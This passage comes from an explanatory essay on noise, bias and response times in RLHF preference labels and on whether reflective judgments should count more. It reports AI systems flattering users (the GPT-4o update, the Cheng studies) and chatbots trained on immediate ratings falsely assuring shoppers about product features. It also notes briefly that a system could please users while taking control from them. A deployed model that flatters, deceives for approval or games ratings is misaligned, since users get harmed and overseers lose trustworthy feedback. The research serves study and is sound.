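With $p$ at 90% and $f$ at 16%, A's share falls to 77% and the fitted score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.2. A still scores higher, as it would for any $f$ below one half, so the smaller gap doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on which option scores higher.

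The effect of wrong labels depended heavily on which pairs were mislabeled. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels on the closest calls, the small model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Flipping the 30% on the clearest pairs changed the rankings of only 23%. This is surprising, since a wrong label on a clear pair pushes the scores hardest. Wu argues that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs, but the result comes from one dataset and needs repeating.

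People's preferences are also least settled on close calls, so real errors are probably most common there. But an annotator who guesses on a close call will still match the original label about half the time. Wu reversed all of these labels, which introduces more errors than guessing would.

### Does the noise average out?

Random errors in labels cancel out when developers collect enough of them, which is why defenders of current practice say inconsistent labels don't matter much. But collecting more labels doesn't remove errors that lean one way, as the earlier example of annotators who always choose the longer reply showed. How much this distinction matters depends on the number of labels and on how closely matched the replies are.

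Suppose 60% of annotators are careful, and 70% of those prefer reply A. If the other 40% guess, A gets 62% of all labels. If they instead always pick the longer reply, and B is longer, A gets 42%. The table shows how often a majority vote picks A.

| Labels collected | Others guess | Others pick the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 42% |
| 5 | 72% | 35% |
| 25 | 89% | 21% |
| 101 | 99% | 5% |

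In general, if a share $s$ of annotators always picks B and a share $p$ of the rest prefers A, B wins when

$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

If careful annotators favour A by 90 to 10, a bias towards B must sway about 44% of annotators to reverse the result. If they favour A by only 55 to 45, swaying about 9% is enough. A small bias can therefore reverse a close result but not a clear one.

Developers can turn some systematic errors into random ones by shuffling where replies appear on the screen. In PRISM-X, people ranked the model on the far right first 28.6% of the time, when chance would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the positions, so this bias didn't favour any particular model. They couldn't shuffle length, and each extra 100 characters raised a reply's odds of being chosen by 57%. This may not be an error, since a longer reply may contain more of what people wanted.

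Averaging also works differently in practice than in the table, because developers often collect only one label per pair. The reward model has to average over different pairs that share a feature, and length is an easy feature to detect. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. So even random errors can bias a reward model towards longer replies.

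The PRISM ratings nevertheless contain a lot of usable information. Kirk and colleagues trained a model on everyone's 2023 ratings, then had returning participants choose blind among opening replies from four models, including the trained model and the original. They picked the trained model's reply 28.5% of the time and the original's 22.0%. If the ratings had been mostly noise, the training shouldn't have helped. But much of the advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. Models trained on the ratings were also more flattering, and participants gave higher ratings to flattering replies.

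## Do people later stand by the AI answers they rated highly?

PRISM participants rated flattering replies highly during the conversation. People can approve of a reply in the moment and change their minds once they see the result. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother, gets a warm reply encouraging the loan, and presses thumbs up. Six months later he has repaid nothing, and the user wishes the chatbot had asked about the brother's earlier debts.

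This regret doesn't show that the rating was careless. The user may have read the reply closely and weighed everything they knew at the time, but lacked an important fact. They may instead have got carried away by the encouragement, or been unlucky, since a sensible loan can still go wrong. A later verdict adds information about the advice, but isn't enough on its own to tell which of these happened.

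Developers mostly collect ratings in the moment, from both ordinary users and paid annotators, whose inconsistency is a separate problem. In 2025, OpenAI saw what can happen when such ratings have more influence over training.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

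OpenAI explained the episode twice. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would in future give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its second, from 2 May, says that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

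Changes that look harmless separately can together make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.6 points more on the main signal, and three changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.25. The honest reply stays ahead after any one or two of the changes, but all three put the flattering reply ahead by 0.15.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These mostly measure approval in the moment, which the training had also rewarded, so the test was badly suited to finding this fault.

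The episode is weaker evidence about whether people changed their minds. OpenAI didn't report asking anyone to reconsider an earlier rating, and the users who complained may not have been those who had pressed thumbs up. It also didn't publish a test of the same update without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can say how much those ratings were to blame. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, nevertheless considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

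### How people rate flattering advice

Experiments can show more directly how flattery affects ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with 1,604 people in total. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour. The forum's users had decided that the person whose role they took was in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum's users.

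In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat each person's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The table compares the flattering version with the critical one.

| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
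| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. So some may have thought carefully about their rating and still approved of the flattery because they took it for an honest assessment.

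Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment to the version published in *Science*, telling 801 people that a reply came from either a person or an AI. People rated replies lower when told an AI had written them, but flattery swayed them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

The comparison may overstate how popular flattery is. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the 9% difference in ratings could partly reflect a dislike of being condemned. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and the critical chatbot criticized participants regardless of what they said. Some of them had presumably behaved well and were right to give the chatbot a low rating. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, at least for anyone who accepts the forum's verdict, and the difference in ratings was just as large.

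At the end of the real-conflict experiment, after collecting the ratings, the researchers revealed that they had assigned the chatbot's opinion in advance. Asking for a second rating then would have been an easy way to learn how many participants still stood by their first.

### After people act on the advice

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that might undermine a user's own judgment. They distinguished three risks: the user might form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might agree that a user's relatives are spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

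To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, a severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds of severe risk were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were more common in conversations about personal matters, appearing in roughly 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

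The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds of risk. The pattern also appeared within individual topics, so more generous ratings of personal conversations don't fully explain it.

The share of thumbs up was well below average in conversations with signs that the harm had happened, where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once. A typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition".

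The data can't establish that people withdraw their approval once they see the consequences. The two sets of ratings come from different conversations, not from the same people before and after they acted. The classifier also often relied on expressions of regret to decide that someone had acted against their values, and people who have just complained to a chatbot are more likely to press thumbs down. The cases of harm would not have included people who sent the same kind of message and were happy with the result, or people who regretted it but never came back to the conversation.

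People who had come to believe something false usually didn't express regret. Their conversations still got an above-average share of thumbs up even when they seemed to have acted on the belief, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. They made comments like "you've opened my eyes". People can correct a rating in hindsight only if they can recognise that something went wrong, so these people would probably give the same favourable rating if asked again later, and with more conviction.

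High ratings for risky conversations might also reflect a settled preference. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that users typically asked for these verdicts and scripts. Someone who finds difficult messages exhausting to write might still be glad a year later that Claude wrote one. The researchers could identify a risk from a conversation's text but usually couldn't see what the user valued.

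To find out whether training encourages such replies, the researchers tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over the user's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each. They then had the preference model pick the best reply from increasingly large sets. The share of risky replies among those picked would rise with the size of the set if the model scored risky replies higher than others, and fall if it scored them lower.

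The share barely changed. The preference model evidently didn't favor these replies the way users who press thumbs up do, but it didn't penalize them either. If a chatbot already tends to take over people's decisions, training it with a model like this probably wouldn't change that. But the prompts were artificial, and the researchers had selected them to provoke bad replies, so the test is weak evidence about everyday conversations.

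### Rating the outcome instead

One remedy is to collect the rating after the person has seen what happened. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad advice to observe the results would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues therefore proposed in *RLHS* (2025) to simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before asking for a rating.

They argue that a rating given in the moment contains a forecast, and that a chatbot can influence the forecast. Let $U(s)$ be how well things turn out for the user if the facts are $s$. Straight after the conversation, the user can only average over what they now believe, $b$. Hindsight replaces those beliefs with the predictions of a simulator, $P$, which doesn't see what the chatbot said:

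$$\text{rating now} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad \text{rating in hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a particular set has only a 10% chance of having it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a chatbot falsely assures the customer that the set has 8K, and the customer becomes 90% confident, the customer's immediate rating is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest reply leads to no purchase and a rating of 0, so training on immediate ratings rewards the lie. In hindsight, the lie is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so hindsight ratings favor the honest reply.

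Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger AI model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the preference labels. They recruited 200 people to test two versions of the shopping chatbot, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned the chatbot about three products. They then decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and could keep or return the product.

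| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, although one served customers much worse. For that chatbot, ratings did not correlate significantly with how well it had served people. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest version.

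The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is the clearest evidence here that people withdraw approval, because the same people rated the same conversation twice. But they lowered their ratings because they learned a new fact. They hadn't necessarily been careless the first time, since they had asked about the product and received a false answer. A shopping task also has an unusually clear outcome, because the television either has 8K or doesn't. People who declined to buy learned nothing further, so they couldn't regret missing a good product.

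### When the simulation is wrong

A simulated outcome may never happen. Liang and colleagues argue that their method tolerates mistakes as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation, because the chatbot then gains nothing by misleading the user. They tested this by replacing the large simulator with the small model they were training as a chatbot. These figures come from simulated customers, and both measures run from −1 to 1.

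| Training feedback | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Most of the improvement remained with the weaker simulator. However, simulating shopping only requires determining whether a product matches a list of features. For the user who might lend money to a brother, the simulator would have to predict how two people will behave for months.

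As with preference labels, systematic errors in a simulator are more dangerous than random ones. If the simulator is wrong about 20% of loans at random, good advice will still usually lead to the better simulated result. But if it always predicts that brothers repay, every rater will see the loan turn out well, and the chatbot will learn to recommend loans, which is bad advice even though the chatbot has no incentive to deceive anyone.

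Even an accurate simulation can stop too soon. In the researchers' analysis, each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. If the simulation covers $N$ steps, and the best and worst possible results of a single step differ by $R$, what it leaves out can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, this limit falls from about 1.1 after 20 steps to 0.05 after 50. A rater who sees only the brother's gratitude in the first week could therefore approve of a loan that causes years of resentment. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of events will need more adaptable simulations.

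### Clicks and stated preferences

Social media companies faced a similar problem earlier because they rank posts largely by what people click on, share or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking amplified emotional and hostile political posts compared with a chronological feed.

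Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they preferred the algorithm's choices by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. Neither difference is large, but Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

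Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People may want such a feed on reflection, or they may have answered the survey out of the same partisan reflex that makes them click. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed.

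A feed can hold people's attention without giving them what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all the chips, and the host takes this as a request for more, but the guest may be hoping someone will move the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

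In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each post has a probability $p$ of hooking the impulsive side, and the user then goes on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective side chooses whether to stay. After each post there is a probability $q$ that the reflective side still wants more, and once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. If a wanted post is worth $v$ on average and the time could bring $W$ elsewhere, these assumptions imply that a user who opens the app can expect

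$$\text{posts seen} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers those they saw only because they couldn't stop. The table uses invented values, with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Posts seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 | 9 |
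| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 | 19 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29 | −9 |

Making the feed more worthwhile and making it harder to put down lengthen sessions by nearly the same amount, but the first doubles the benefit and the second almost eliminates it. In the last row, the user's reflective side expects a loss, so the user doesn't open the app. A company that measures only session length would see steady gains until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

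In the model, only the reflective side's preferences count as the user's own, which is a contestable assumption. The company is assumed to want only to make its users better off, so its problem doesn't depend on greed. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by treating longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction.

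## Can a learning algorithm tell considered feedback from reflexive feedback?

The time someone takes over a single choice may be a more useful guide to what they want than the length of a session, which is a poor one. Since 2024, researchers have designed several algorithms that learn from response times as well as choices, treating a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. This works if people weigh the options before they answer, but the algorithms can badly misjudge preferences if people don't.

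### Getting strength from speed

A preference label shows which reply an annotator chose, but not how much better they thought it was. The drift-diffusion model offers a way to estimate this. Score each choice of reply A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. For someone with drift $v$ and threshold $a$ who starts halfway between the thresholds, the formulas given earlier imply

$$\text{mean choice} = P - (1-P) = \tanh(av), \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

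Dividing the first by the second cancels the hyperbolic tangent:

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}} = \frac{v}{a}$$

If everyone has the same threshold, this ratio ranks preferences by strength. Someone who quickly picks A almost every time gets a high score, while someone who wavers and takes a long time gets a score near zero.

Response times are most useful for easy choices. Suppose two shoppers with a threshold of 1 dislike a product, one with a drift of 2 towards skipping it and the other with a drift of 3. The first skips it 98.2% of the time and the second 99.8%, so an analyst would need hundreds of answers to tell them apart by their choices. But the first takes 0.48 time units on average and the second 0.33, a difference that would show up after a few dozen answers.

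*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* applies the ratio to a bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses each question and has limited time to find a person's favourite option. The researchers fitted the model to each of 112 participants from three experiments on food choices, then simulated their answers to the algorithm's questions. For all three experiments, the algorithm found the favourite more reliably when it used response times as well as choices. Asking mostly about close calls, where choices alone carry more information, worked less well. Close calls take longer to answer, and the algorithm has to predict which questions will be close.

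The paper's theory also suggests that response times may not help when people have a low threshold. If so, the method is least useful for people who answer carelessly, whether or not it also misjudges them.

### When the time estimates are wrong

In RLHF, developers rarely ask the same question often enough to measure its average decision time, so they have to predict it. Any error in the prediction carries over to the estimated strength of the preference. If the true strength is 2 and the predicted time is 20% too long, the ratio gives an estimate of 1.67.

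*Preference Learning with Response Time* reduces this problem with a training loss that also uses a rough first estimate of the preference, for example one based on choices alone. With enough data, the error that remains is approximately

$$\text{error in first estimate} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{true mean time}}{\text{predicted mean time}}\right)$$

If the first estimate is 1.6, it is 0.4 too low. With the same 20% error in the predicted time, the method gives 1.93, an error of about 0.07, because the two moderate errors multiply to give a smaller one.

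In simulations with 2,000 pairs, this method estimated preferences more accurately than training on choices alone, especially when the simulated people were cautious. At a threshold of 2.5, it cut the mean squared error from 20.2 to 10.1. But when the researchers used the estimates to choose between new options, the simpler method that ignores errors in the times did almost as well. Both lost roughly 13% to 20% less reward than the choice-only method, so most of the practical benefit came from using the times at all.

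The researchers also report gains on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of AI-generated images. However, they used a scoring model in place of people and generated the choices and response times with a drift-diffusion process. The result shows that the method works if people behave like this simulation, but doesn't establish that they do.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

A fast reader may answer in half the time a slow reader takes without having a stronger preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from a single annotator. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the fastest choices the largest score gaps.

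Suppose an annotator makes one choice in four seconds and another in nine. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the amounts by which the reward model scores the chosen reply above the rejected one in each pair. Training tries to maximise

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents a pair with no score gap. It pushes both gaps above zero, so the model still learns which replies the annotator chose. If the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 0.5, the product is 0.46. If the gaps are swapped, it is 0.14. With a single comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

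In simulations, it matched the standard model with 61% to 83% of the data. But ranking answers by response time performed poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI-written replies and the software recorded how long they took. This is probably because the recorded time also includes rating the strength of each preference, judging several qualities separately and justifying the answers, so it may be a poor measure of how long people took to choose.

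This is weak evidence against using response times in general, but it is the most relevant test of these methods, because real people judged AI text.

### Averaging over people who disagree

Even careful annotators want different things, and choices alone can't always reveal their average preference. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer reply A, with a drift of 0.5 towards A, while 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2 towards B. On average, the group prefers B by 0.25. But with a threshold of 1, about 52% of the labels favour A, and a reward model trained on them will rank A first however many labels the developers collect. Dividing the group's mean choice by its mean response time also gives a result slightly in favour of A.

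Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by converting each answer into a number that depends on its response time and averaging the numbers. If the shared threshold is 1, a choice made after 0.1 time units counts as a preference of 9, one made after 0.5 as about 1, and one made after 1 as 0.16. They prove that the average equals the group's true average preference, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. The method also estimates the threshold from the response times, so developers don't need to know it.

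The tests used simulated data and 13,793 real choices by 98 people between money today and $10 later. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate of how people trade money against delay had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The choice-only method levelled off at about 0.994. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but both methods were close to the target. The target was also an estimate, made by fitting the choice-only model to each person separately.

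Response times might also help a model adapt to someone new. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, that infers a person's preferences from a few example choices without retraining. They prove that a simplified one-layer version can remain biased however many choices it is given, and that adding response times can remove the bias. A larger network might extract more from the choices alone, so response times may not be essential in practice.

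### The careless and habitual respondents

All these methods treat speed as a sign of strength. The table uses the four invented respondents from the earlier discussion of response times to show what happens when that is wrong. It assumes an analyst has plenty of answers from each person and believes that everyone has a threshold of 1.

| Respondent | True preference | Estimate from choices alone | Choice divided by time | Both combined |
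|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weak preference, careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak preference, careless | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| No preference, approves by habit | 0 | 1.47 | 4.74 | 2.64 |

The careless respondent often contradicts themselves, so their choices alone make a weak preference look even weaker. Dividing by response time makes the same preference look more than three times as strong as it is. The habitual approver has no preference, but says yes so quickly and so often that they score 4.74, more than twice the score of the person with the strongest real preference. Adding response times can therefore give the most weight to the least considered answers.

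The last column multiplies the two estimates and takes the square root. Choices alone give $av$ and the ratio gives $v/a$, so the threshold $a$ cancels and the careless respondent's score is correct. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* includes such an estimator, although it performed less consistently than the simple ratio in the simulations. Those simulations treated each participant separately, so differences in caution between people couldn't distort the results. The combined method also needs enough answers to estimate how often someone would make each choice, and it still assigns a strong preference to the habitual approver.

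The correction in *Preference Learning with Response Time* deals with errors in predicting how long people take, so it doesn't solve the problem either. An analyst could know the habitual approver's average time exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Careless people can also distort the results for everyone else. Echenique and colleagues show that when people's thresholds differ, their method's estimate of the shared threshold tends towards the lowest in the group. Suppose a few careless annotators pull it down to 0.3. A choice made after 0.09 time units, which is typical for them, then counts as about 0.5. A choice made after 0.48, the average for the respondent with a strong preference, counts as less than a millionth. Since the theorem holds for any share of careless people, even a small minority could have this effect in a large enough dataset.

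### Guarding against careless answers

Estimating a separate threshold for each person corrects for the careless respondent's lack of caution, but it requires many answers per person, which anonymous datasets don't provide. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a threshold for each known group instead, such as everyone who used the same interface. That helps if the groups differ in caution, but not if each group contains a few careless people.

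Comparing each annotator's response times only with their own also helps. *ResponseRank* gives no extra weight to a careless annotator who answers everything quickly, because it ignores overall speed. That annotator's times barely vary with the difficulty of the question, so the ranking of their responses is mostly noise. But if a careful annotator gets tired after an hour and starts clicking through, those clicks become their fastest responses, and the method treats them as their strongest preferences. Ranking each session separately would help only if the annotator stayed equally attentive throughout a session.

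Developers can also remove answers that fail the reading-time check described earlier. A version of Echenique and colleagues' method applies a similar filter. It estimates a fixed reading time, subtracts it from each response time, and drops answers with almost no time left for deciding. The estimate comes mainly from the fastest answers, so people who don't read could lower it and pass the filter. A minimum based on the number of words would be harder to distort, though either filter would also remove some good answers.

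None of these measures fully deals with habit, because someone can read a prompt and still start out close to "yes". An analyst could also estimate each person's starting point, but would need to see enough of their rare refusals. For preference labels, shuffling the order of the replies is a simpler partial remedy, since it turns a habit of clicking left into random noise. This doesn't work for permission prompts, because "approve" has to mean the same thing wherever the button is.

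The bandit researchers also suggest tracking people's eyes and ignoring the response time when their attention lapses. This could work in a laboratory, but it would be expensive and intrusive for thousands of annotators working at home.

### Reading usually takes longer than deciding

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations or from choices about food and money. People can recognize two snacks almost instantly, so nearly all the variation in their response times comes from the decision. When people compare two chatbot replies, their response times also depend on how long they spend reading.

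At the reading speed assumed earlier, an annotator needs 144 seconds to read two 300-word replies, and might then decide in ten. If the analyst overestimates the reading time by 10%, the error is 14 seconds, and the estimated decision time is negative. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that ignoring the time not spent deciding made little difference, but that result comes from the food experiments. The other papers' corrections for this time also work best when the error is small compared with the decision time.

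People also start forming a preference while they read. An annotator might notice a false claim in the first sentence of one reply and skim the rest, so there may be no clear point where reading ends and deciding begins.

Better timing records would help. Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard preference datasets for language models don't log response times, although recording them would cost almost nothing. MultiPref is an exception, but it records only a total for the whole form, which isn't enough. Annotation software could log when each reply appears, when the annotator switches to another window, and when they make their choice, before it asks them anything else. It could also show the replies one at a time, which would make reading time easier to measure but might change how people compare the replies.

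### Checks that don't rely on speed

Repeating a small share of the comparisons is a more direct way to find annotators who aren't paying attention. Suppose a developer repeats 5% of them. An annotator who labels 200 pairs will see ten again, ideally in a later session and with the two replies swapped. If the developer flags anyone who changes at least three of those ten answers, the test will catch about 95% of annotators who pick replies at random. It will also wrongly flag about 7% of careful annotators, assuming they change 10% of their answers.

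Swapping the positions of the two replies makes the check stronger, because someone who always clicks left will contradict themselves every time. But someone who always picks the longer reply will still pass every time. The repeated pairs should include some with a clear difference in quality, since careful people often change their minds about close calls. Ten repeats provide some information about the annotator, but very little about which of the other 190 labels they considered.

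Changing the wording can catch different habits than simple repetition does. For example, annotators could sometimes have to pick the worse reply instead of the better one. An annotator who clicks on the better-looking reply without reading the instructions will then give contradictory answers. This takes about as much effort as simple repetition, plus the work of writing equivalent versions. It may also flag careful annotators who have read the same instruction a hundred times and reasonably expect it to stay the same.

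Once developers know which annotators are inconsistent, they can give them less weight instead of excluding them. In the earlier example where half of the annotators clicked at random, the score gap between two replies fell from 2.2 to 0.85. Counting each random clicker as a tenth of a careful annotator would raise it to about 1.85, but developers have to identify the right people. If they rely on inconsistency alone, they will also give less weight to people who are torn, and they won't reduce the effect of consistent habits.

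The evidence for asking annotators how sure they are is weak, though the method seems simpler. Annotators for the MultiPref dataset marked each preference as slight or clear. When Kaufmann and colleagues used these answers, the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They attribute the small gain to noisy self-reports and the uneven numbers of "slight" and "clear" answers. Someone who picks a reply by habit can also pick "clear" by habit, and each extra question makes the total response time harder to interpret.

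Agreement between annotators worked better. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, and treating pairs with more agreement as stronger preferences raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. The method also matched the standard model using about 30% fewer pairs, but the comparison favours it because it used all four judgments of each pair while the standard model used only one. A developer who has to pay for three more judgments per pair may do better to collect labels on new pairs. Agreement also can't show whether any one person considered the question. Four annotators may agree just because they all prefer longer replies, and a thoughtful person's unusual view will look like noise.

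### Does filtering improve the trained model?

Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model, and research on response times hasn't settled the question. The agreement result is encouraging, but it concerns weighting rather than filtering, and it was measured on the reward model rather than on a chatbot trained with it. Kaufmann and colleagues trained simulated robots and a simulated car with their reward models. Behaviour generally improved, although many differences were within the margin of error. They say large-scale tests on language models have yet to be done.

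A fair test would compare chatbots trained on all the labels, on only those that pass the checks, and on a random selection of the same size as the filtered set. The random selection matters because a change in training can help for reasons unrelated to label quality. For instance, Kaufmann and colleagues found that on MultiPref's own test data, even random rankings of preference strength beat their main version of the standard model, apparently by reducing overfitting. The advantage disappeared on RewardBench 2.

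The developers would also need to keep the cost equal, since money spent on repeats could have paid for more labels. They couldn't judge the results only by how well each model predicts new labels from the same annotators, because if those annotators choose longer replies by habit, a model that has learned the habit will score well. A better measure would be whether people still prefer the resulting chatbot's answers after having time to check them.

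## Should the considered answer always count for more?

Judging a chatbot by what people prefer after checking its answers assumes that their more careful verdict should count for more, as does any attempt to filter out reflexive answers. Philosophers have good arguments for this assumption. But thinking made choices worse in some experiments, and a hasty refusal may deserve respect even if the person would later have changed their mind.

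### The case for reflection

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires, and that this matters for which actions are really theirs. His best-known example is an unwilling drug addict, who wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire, and takes the drug anyway. Similarly, a developer may want to get rid of a permission prompt but not want to be someone who approves commands without reading them.

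Frankfurt's test doesn't depend on speed. Someone who refuses cookies in half a second, and is glad to be someone who does, passes it. But the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority. A person who grew up in a strict household may wish they didn't want a day off, but that wish isn't obviously more their own than the desire for the day off.

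The political philosopher John Rawls favoured reflection for a different reason. He wanted to know which moral judgments a theory of justice should start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he chose those that people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and don't stand to gain from the result. These conditions exclude startled answers almost by definition.

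Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, which critics think goes too far. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone with far-right commitments feels a weak pull towards equality and liberty. If they discard every judgment they aren't confident about, they lose the ones that might have changed their mind. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* likewise argues against filtering judgments before reflection begins. Rawls himself thought people should revise even considered judgments when they meet a better argument.

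Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that AI systems serve people's "short-term preferences-on-reflection". A forum comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, explains these as what you would want to happen soon if you had a long time to think. It compares them to the move a chess program picks after searching many continuations, rather than the first move it comes up with.

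Christiano argues for reflection on the grounds that people can't always judge their own situation. A user may feel in control of an AI system that has stopped taking orders, so a system that served only the user's current impressions could satisfy the user while taking control away from them. But nobody has time to think at length about each action, so the system has to predict what the user would decide if they did. If it predicts wrongly, it will overrule what the user said in favour of something they would never have wanted.

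### When thinking makes choices worse

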